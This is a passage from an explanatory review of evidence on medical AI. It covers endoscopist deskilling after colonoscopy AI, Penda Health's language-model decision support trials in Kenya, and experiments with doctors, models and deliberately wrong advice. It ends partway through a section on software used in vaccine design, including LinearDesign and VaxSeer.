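| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

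Without centre 3, the drop would be 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the worst centre after seeing the results biases the analysis against the study's finding, but it shows how much that finding depends on a few people. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could be due to chance.

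Siddique concluded that the best performers may be most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues raise another possibility, regression to the mean. A centre that does unusually well for three months, partly by luck, will tend to do less well in the next three. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but not why the average fell, since nobody had selected the centres for strong initial results.

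### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Endoscopists may also have hurried, although the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the total workload may not have grown much. The researchers had no data on inspection times, which would have helped to check whether endoscopists hurried.

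The recorded differences between patients don't explain the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. For example, a fall of five percentage points in the share of patients over 60 would lower the detection rate by about one percentage point, and the increase in men would offset about half of that. Unrecorded differences remain a concern, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

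With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the earlier rate of 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or working conditions would lower detection both with and without the software, as happened here. Deskilling could do the same, but only if the endoscopists had become so much less careful that the software couldn't make up for it.

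However, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and endoscopists found eight cancers in the later period compared with six before. If the later patients had simply been healthier, these numbers should have fallen too. A drop only in small, easily missed adenomas suggests that endoscopists inspected less carefully, either because they relied on the software or because they rushed, but the counts are too small to be sure.

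The drop is probably real, but its cause has not been established. A comparison with Polish centres that never introduced AI would have helped most in finding the cause, because the screening suspension affected them too.

The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou made several of these criticisms in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). She added that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients had been randomised to "off" days, so staff might have influenced who got AI. She also noted that the detection rates were low compared with the American target of 35%. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

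In their reply to letters in the journal that December, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also repeated the paper's suggestion that many AI trials may overstate the software's benefit. In these trials, the same endoscopists work with and without the software, so if using it makes them worse without it, the comparison group does badly and the software looks better than it is. Zhou objected that this is hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI. The Danish trial allows a rough check because its endoscopists switched between working with and without AI every two weeks. Their rate of 58.1% in screening patients without AI was well within the normal Danish range of 42% to 73%, so there is no obvious sign of the problem there.

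### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without GI Genius, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

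| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly. For the experienced endoscopists, a simple calculation from the counts gives a range for the change from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely by this measure. The less experienced group found more polyps while using the software. Their rate still looks higher afterwards, but mostly because the endoscopists who found fewer polyps did few of the final colonoscopies. A model that allows for differences between endoscopists shows almost no lasting gain.

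This result doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of vigilance may fade once the software is gone. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less careful endoscopist would probably miss first.

A Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura came closer to the Polish conditions, since its 53 endoscopists worked both with and without AI for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others stayed about the same. Over three years, the endoscopists may also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

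In the same data, Henry and East found that invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas, those closest to cancer, made up a larger share of what endoscopists found without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reports 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 invasive cancers found without AI, compared with 72 and 16 with it.

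The published percentages exaggerate the difference. They match those counts only if they are shares of all the lesions found, and finding more tiny polyps with AI lowers the share of every other kind. If the matched groups were the same size, high-grade adenomas were about equally common in both. The gap in cancers remains, but those tumours averaged 20.6 millimetres across and would be hard to overlook. Okumura attributes the gap to differences between the patients, which is the more likely explanation.

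In October 2026, Sánchez reasonably judged that studies like these don't establish how large the effect of reliance is or how long it lasts. The Polish result is a good reason to investigate further, and the later studies make a permanent loss of six points look unlikely. None of them rules out a smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors are using the software.

### Keeping the human check

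Even a modest loss of skill would matter, because rules for medical AI often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose 100 polyps appear on the screen. The software marks 90, and an attentive endoscopist working alone would notice 75. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss two or three. If the endoscopist becomes less watchful and would notice only 60 alone, together they miss four, so the clinic's detection figures hardly change. But when the software is off, the endoscopist misses 40 polyps instead of 25.

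Endoscopists do sometimes have to work without AI, because equipment fails or a hospital abandons a product. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried GI Genius for three months, found no benefit (a detection rate of 40.1% with it and 41.8% without) and stopped using it. Less watchful endoscopists may also be less likely to notice when an update or a new camera makes the software worse.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, distinguish this slow change from automation bias, which experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice test for. They argue that practising a task less isn't harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software fails or misleads them. They propose regular work or simulation with the software off, separate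 audits of performance with and without it, and displays that show how uncertain the software is.

There is little evidence yet that any of this works. If AI caused the Polish decline, having days without AI was not enough to prevent it, because the software was off for almost half the colonoscopies in the later period. Practice might need to include feedback on what the endoscopist missed. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have sessions without AI and formal tests of their unaided ability, since people who learn with the software on may never develop a good search technique. The Norwegian trial found no sign of such harm, but three of its seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

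Budzyń and colleagues also mention "cognitive forcing", making people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. This is fairly easy in breast screening. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the software's marks only after looking at the images without them. Colonoscopy software marks live video, so the endoscopist can't decide first without inspecting each stretch of bowel twice.

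Separate audits are the most practical of these proposals, but they require many colonoscopies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and another 825 from after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each before and 34 after. A hospital could therefore monitor its endoscopists as a group, but it would take years to tell whether any one of them had got worse. It would also have to start counting before it installed the software, to have a baseline unaided rate for comparison.

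## Language models in diagnosis: clinics in Kenya and controlled experiments

Each system in the earlier cases is designed to detect something its developer chose in advance, such as a polyp or the onset of sepsis. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no fixed task. A doctor can type in a patient's symptoms and test results in any order and ask for likely diagnoses, a treatment plan or a prescription check, and the model replies in ordinary sentences.

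Accuracy is harder to define for a list of possible diagnoses than for a mammography score, because the list has no threshold and researchers have to decide what counts as a correct answer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on patients at a Boston clinic. The final diagnosis was on the system's list for 90% of patients, but among the first three entries for only 75%.

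Answers also vary with the wording of the question, and can differ even when the same question is repeated. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds and then ran every case three times, whereas a busy doctor types a question once, in whatever words come to mind.

### Penda Health's automatic second opinion

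Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. In early 2024 Penda gave the officers a button that sent their notes to a language model for comments, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

The next version, AI Consult, began running automatically in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When a clinical officer finishes typing in one part of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions, a summary of the relevant guidelines and example answers. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns. Yellow appears as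 a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change anything.

Penda defines each alert colour in written instructions, mostly through examples. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for gaps in patients' histories that the clinics didn't routinely fill, so staff made the instructions more lenient but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature. Changing the examples has much the same effect as moving a threshold, but staff can find out how many alerts will result only by trying it.

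### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know which group a visit came from, or that the study involved AI. They rated four aspects of care from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

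The main results cover visits from March 1 onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The approximate error rates below follow from the published reductions:

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
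| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where it was used.

When two of the physicians read the same record, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Random disagreement wouldn't favour either group. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician asked a mother about her baby's breathing but didn't write down the answer, the physicians may have counted an error. A prompt to write it down would then remove the error without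 changing the baby's care.

The tool also needed a lot of promotion. During the first month, it reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they each compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. The share of visits in which the model's first check of any part of the record was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid an alert.

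Patients didn't clearly benefit. Fewer than four in ten answered when Penda phoned them eight days later. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group weren't feeling better (p = 0.23).

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. Blinding the ratings gave some protection against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result, so a more independent trial was needed.

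### The trial that followed patients for 14 days

That trial is probably the strongest prospective evidence on language models published in 2026, because it was randomised and its main outcome was what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design, analysis or reporting. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

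The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each was in, and physicians from an independent Kenyan panel judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics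 like Zimmerman, the AI group's overall failure rate will look worse even if the tool helps at every clinic. The adjustment is reasonable, but an estimate that depends on it so heavily deserves some caution.

By either calculation, the difference could be due to chance. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Their results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

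The same panel rated 2,000 records and found that diagnoses and treatment plans were appropriate more often in the AI group. The trial team's summary, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (University of Birmingham), puts this finding in its headline. The finding has the same weakness as the earlier result, because the panel was judging notes that the tool had helped to write. Clinicians in the two groups prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often and were about equally likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI, while running the model cost $0.04.

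Fourteen days may be too short to detect some benefits. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial would not have counted a missed condition that took months to cause problems.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified.

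Clinicians had also accepted bad advice from the 2024 version. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these, 67 ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, however, the tool's advice removed a risk from the clinician's original notes. Penda's audit of 100 cases earlier that year had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so Penda's reviewers probably applied a more lenient standard, unless the tool had changed in between.

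### Doctors with a model and the model alone

Controlled experiments with written cases avoid the difficulties of a busy clinic and let researchers test the model without a doctor. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer awarded points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or contradicted each one, and sensible next steps.

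Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. That figure comes from three runs of six cases, and GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because it listed findings for and against a diagnosis more thoroughly. Still, the doctors gained little from a program that could outscore them. Possible explanations, which the experiment didn't test, are that they asked worse questions than the researchers did or dismissed correct suggestions that didn't fit their first impression.

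Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. There are at least two others close to it, both of which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists, and in these the doctors did gain from the model:

| Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 written cases (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
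| Deciding on treatment and next steps, 5 written cases (Goh and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in a list of ten, 302 published cases (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) | PaLM 2, with medical training | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with a model did not beat the model alone in any of the three experiments, although they came very close in the second. The models tested are all old. Brodeur's group has since tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), on the records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, it named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians. That study didn't test doctors and the model together.

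### Deliberately wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included training in how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and was free to use or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

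Doctors who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who got the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong answer. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the three cases without errors, the unadjusted drop of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a drop of about 23 points on the three with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have been over 30 points among those who read a wrong answer.

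The experiment had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether doctors do worse with faulty advice than with no advice, or whether the training helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. According to that review, wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly compared with the baseline, while correct advice improved their accuracy a great deal.

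Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than real software would be, and nobody's health was at stake. Doctors may be misled just as easily by each other, since in another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors believed it came from a human expert.

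### Patients who ask a model directly

People who type their own symptoms into a chatbot usually have no doctor to check the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. Participants often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

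Scores on written cases overstate how well a language model would work for a patient at home, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out many of the details that matter for diagnosis. A written case might describe a 58-year-old smoker with chest pressure that started on the stairs and spreads to his jaw. The same man at home might type that he has had bad heartburn since lunch. The cases that Goh and colleagues used also included physical examination findings and laboratory results, which a patient at home doesn't have.

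Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in conditions closer to real use. From April to November 2025, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and summary before the visit. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. With 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%.

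Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient, and they had also received AMIE's suggestions, so their lists weren't independent of AMIE's. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and AMIE's suggestions might have influenced that too.

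The study also provides little evidence about unsupervised use, because it had safeguards that someone asking a chatbot about chest pain on their own would not have. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who could only use a phone. After each chat, the supervising physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

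### Whether a human check improves the result

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The usual argument for this is that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) that once a model is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor's corrections will make its results worse.

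*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results where people did better than the AI, but where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor who reviews them corrects four of the ten wrong answers but also overrules one in ten of the right ones, which is nine. The total falls to 85. If the same doctor reviews a model that gets only 70 right, she corrects 12 wrong answers and spoils seven right ones, and the total rises to 75. In general, a review improves accuracy only if

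(share of wrong answers corrected) × (1 − model's accuracy) > (share of right answers overruled) × (model's accuracy)

At 90% accuracy, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one, and at 95%, more than 19 times as likely.

The formula gives every mistake equal weight, although some do more harm than others. A doctor who orders nine unnecessary blood tests but stops one fatal overdose has probably done more good than harm. Language models make severe errors often enough to matter. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 models on 100 real consultations in which the worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases.

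Clinicians' review was a poor safeguard at Penda. They kept more than half of the harmful suggestions in 2024 and ignored nearly a quarter of the red alerts in 2025, most of which were sound. But the model couldn't have worked alone, because it received only what the clinicians had typed. In three of the 12 patient safety reports during the first Penda study, it couldn't have prevented the problem because the necessary details were never recorded or the patient left too early.

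Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. One exception is a randomised trial from 2023 in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a numerical target, so it is more like autonomous retinal screening than general practice. Two of the four authors have a financial stake in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

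*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution on the basis of medicine's long experience with efforts to improve quality. The Kenyan trial supports that caution, since better notes and plans didn't measurably improve patients' health. For now, the case for keeping a clinician in charge of general diagnosis is stronger, because no trial has shown that a language model can safely treat ordinary patients alone. This doesn't mean that every human check makes care safer. As models improve, the arithmetic will also favour Emanuel's side more, unless doctors get better at telling good advice from bad.

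A trial could settle much of this by comparing doctors, doctors with a model and a model alone on the same kind of real patients, but liability and regulation make the last group hard to include. Clinics can at least measure how often their staff correct wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They would also have to check visits without alerts, because in the first Penda study the physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where AI Consult's final treatment check was green.

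## Vaccine research before human trials: antigens, mRNA sequences and influenza strains

Doctors and patients act on a diagnostic system's output within minutes or days, but vaccine researchers may need years to find out whether a program's output was useful. Software can help them find an antigen, build a particle that displays it, write the genetic instructions for it, or forecast which strains of a virus will circulate. News reports often call all of this AI, but of the four main examples below, only the influenza forecast uses machine learning, which means it learns from past data as the diagnostic systems do.

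### Searching a genome for antigens

Meningococcus B is a bacterium that causes meningitis and sepsis and can kill a healthy baby within a day. Vaccines against its close relatives target their sugar coating, but the coating of type B is identical to sugars on human cells, especially in the developing brain. The immune system mostly ignores it, and many scientists feared that a vaccine that made the immune system attack the coating would also harm the body's own tissue. In *Craig Venter, a microbiologist*, the head of a research group at the company Chiron recalls that by the mid-1990s the group had tried every available technology and failed.

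In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a free-living organism, another bacterium. This suggested a different approach, which was to read the whole genome of meningococcus B and list every protein that antibodies might be able to reach. Masignani, Pizza and Moxon (2019), in *The Development of a Vaccine Against Meningococcus B Using Reverse Vaccinology*, describe how Chiron, Oxford University and an American genome institute did this from 1998. Software predicted from each gene where its protein would end up, since antibodies can't reach proteins deep inside the cell. The researchers then made the remaining proteins and injected them into mice:

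| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Possible genes in the genome | 2,158 |
| Software predicts a protein that antibodies might reach | 600 |
| Researchers manage to produce the protein | 350 |
| Tests find the protein on the bacterium's surface | 91 |
| Antibodies from the mice help kill the bacterium | 28 |
| Researchers choose the protein for the vaccine | 3 |

The software removed 72% of the genes before anyone tested them, and laboratory work removed nearly all the rest. The 28 antigens that remained could trigger antibodies that kill the bacterium, and scientists had found far fewer such antigens in the previous 50 years. Nobody ran these tests on the 1,558 genes the software removed, so the number of useful antigens it missed is unknown.

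Automatic programs misidentified where the gene for fHbp, one of the final three proteins, begins. This hid the signal that marks fHbp as a surface protein, until a researcher inspected the sequence and found the true start.

These methods relied mostly on rules and comparisons with known proteins. Some gene-finding programs of the time fit simple statistics to DNA, but they had little in common with today's neural networks. The team had its 600 candidates 18 months after sequencing began. European regulators approved the vaccine in 2013, and after the UK began giving it to babies in 2015, it was 83% effective against the disease. The vaccine also contains pieces of the outer membrane of a New Zealand strain, which came from older research and not from the genome search.

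### Building a particle for SKYCovione

SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine from the South Korean company SK bioscience, is the first medicine made with computational protein design, according to Precision Vaccinations (2023). Its designers used the Rosetta software to design the particle that carries the antigen. The antigen itself is a natural fragment of the virus's spike protein, which attaches to human cells at that fragment. Walls, Fiala and colleagues chose it because about 90% of the neutralising activity in recovered patients' blood targets it (*Elicitation of Potent Neutralizing Antibody Responses by Designed Protein Nanoparticle Vaccines*, 2020).

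This fragment is small and provokes only a weak immune response on its own. The immune system responds more strongly to a surface covered with many copies of the same protein, as on a real virus, so the team attached 60 copies of the fragment to a ball of protein 28 nanometres wide. The ball consists of 20 clusters of three proteins and 12 clusters of five, which assemble by themselves when researchers mix them. Each protein in the clusters of three carries one copy of the fragment.

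*Second career of a biosynthetic enzyme* explains the general method for designing such particles. Researchers choose a symmetrical shape and natural protein clusters that suit it. The program places copies of a cluster around the shape, then slides them in and out and rotates them until their surfaces fit closely. Next it changes the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) where the clusters touch, to find the combination that holds them together with the lowest energy. Researchers make the best designs and check whether the particles form.

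Rosetta is mainly a search guided by physics and geometry, although its energy calculations include some terms fitted to known protein structures. Newer design work relies on machine learning. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* names AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, which help design new proteins.

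In mice, the particles produced ten times as many neutralising antibodies as the whole spike protein, at a fifth of the dose. A phase 3 trial then compared SKYCovione with the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine in about 4,000 adults. The Institute for Protein Design's *COVID-19 vaccine with IPD nanoparticles wins full approval abroad* reports that SKYCovione produced about three times as many neutralising antibodies. Antibody levels rose at least fourfold in 98% of SKYCovione recipients and 87% of Oxford/AstraZeneca recipients.

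The institute, which designed the particle, calls SKYCovione "more effective" based on these antibody results, but they don't compare how many people fell ill. SKYCovione also contains an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so the trial can't show how much of the advantage came from the particle. The mouse experiments are better evidence on that point. According to *Advances in virus-like particle-based SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, the stronger response was to the original form of the virus, which the Omicron variant had replaced by the time Korea approved the vaccine in 2022.

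Researchers can reuse a carrier that works, so for a new virus they may only have to change the antigen, although they would still have to test the resulting vaccine. *Protein Nanoparticles as Vaccine Platforms for Human and Zoonotic Viruses* describes the same particle carrying a protein from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. Mice and monkeys given this combination produced ten times as many neutralising antibodies as those given the protein alone.

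### Writing mRNA with LinearDesign

An mRNA vaccine contains instructions that the patient's cells use to make an antigen. Cells read mRNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon stands for one amino acid. There are 64 codons but only 20 common amino acids, so most amino acids can be encoded by several different codons. The coronavirus spike protein has 1,273 amino acids, with about three possible codons each on average, so roughly 2.4 × 10^632 different mRNA sequences encode the same protein.

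The choice of mRNA sequence affects how tightly the strand folds back and pairs with itself, and tightly folded strands break down more slowly. It also affects protein production, which tends to increase when the sequence uses codons that cells use often. The usual method, codon optimisation, picks these common codons but does little for stability.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm for optimized mRNA design improves stability and immunogenicity*, combined the two aims in LinearDesign, which looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

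score = E − λ × n × ln(CAI)

E is the energy of the strand's most stable fold, and a lower E means a more stable fold. n is the number of amino acids. CAI, the codon adaptation index, is 1 if every codon is the one the cell uses most often for its amino acid, and falls towards 0 as the codons get rarer. The designer sets λ, the weight on codon use.

Suppose that replacing the most common codon with one half as common lets the strand form an extra pair and lowers E by 3 units. The switch also adds a penalty of λ × 0.69 to the score. At λ = 4 the penalty is 2.8, so the algorithm uses the rarer codon. At λ = 5 it is 3.5, so the algorithm keeps the most common one.

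Calculating this score for every spike sequence would take about 10^616 billion years. LinearDesign instead represents all the sequences as paths through one network, where sequences with a common stretch share that part of the path. It finds the best fold for each short stretch once, stores it, and combines the stored results to find the best folds for longer stretches. Linguists use the same technique to pick the most likely sentence from many that sound alike. The search takes 11 minutes and is guaranteed to find the best sequence for the chosen λ. A faster version that keeps only the 500 most promising options at each step takes under three minutes and finds a sequence with an energy within 1.2% of the best.

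LinearDesign doesn't learn from examples, so it isn't machine learning, although *Enhanced Th1 Cellular Immunity Induced by an RSV-F mRNA Vaccine* lists it among advances in AI. Its results also depend on its scoring formula, which doesn't account for the unwanted immune reactions that very long folded stretches may trigger. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues chose to test seven sequences that fell short of the formula's optimum.

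The researchers compared the new mRNA designs with a codon-optimised sequence from a Chinese vaccine that had entered a phase 1 trial. In a warm salt solution, the most stable new mRNA had a half-life of 20 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for the older sequence. Human cells in the laboratory made 2.9 times as much spike protein from this mRNA as from the older sequence. In groups of six mice, the four best-placed designs produced 57 to 128 times as many binding antibodies and 9 to 20 times as many neutralising antibodies as the older sequence.

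The paper's abstract gives the figure of 128 but leaves out the smaller gain in neutralising antibodies, which matter more for protection. The ratios look large partly because the older sequence hardly worked in the mice. Two of the new designs also did better than the Pfizer-BioNTech sequence, but the researchers had removed that vaccine's chemically modified letters and two mutations that stabilise the spike. The experiment therefore doesn't show that LinearDesign would improve on the actual Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Several of the researchers worked for Baidu, which developed the algorithm, or for the vaccine company StemiRNA.

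A second test, with a protein from the virus that causes shingles, showed that stability and codon use both matter. Cells made less protein from the most stable sequence, which had the rarest codons, than from three designs that balanced the two.

### Choosing influenza strains with VaxSeer

Influenza viruses change so quickly that WHO reviews the vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. According to *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, experts choose the strains about nine months before the season because manufacturers need time to make and deliver doses. If a different strain takes over in the meantime, the vaccine protects less well.

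VaxSeer, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2025, uses two models to help select flu vaccine strains. Gordon explains in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection* that the first, a protein language model, learns from decades of virus sequences to predict how common each strain will be. It processes amino acids somewhat as a chatbot processes words. The second model predicts the result of a standard laboratory test of how well antibodies against a vaccine strain block a circulating strain.

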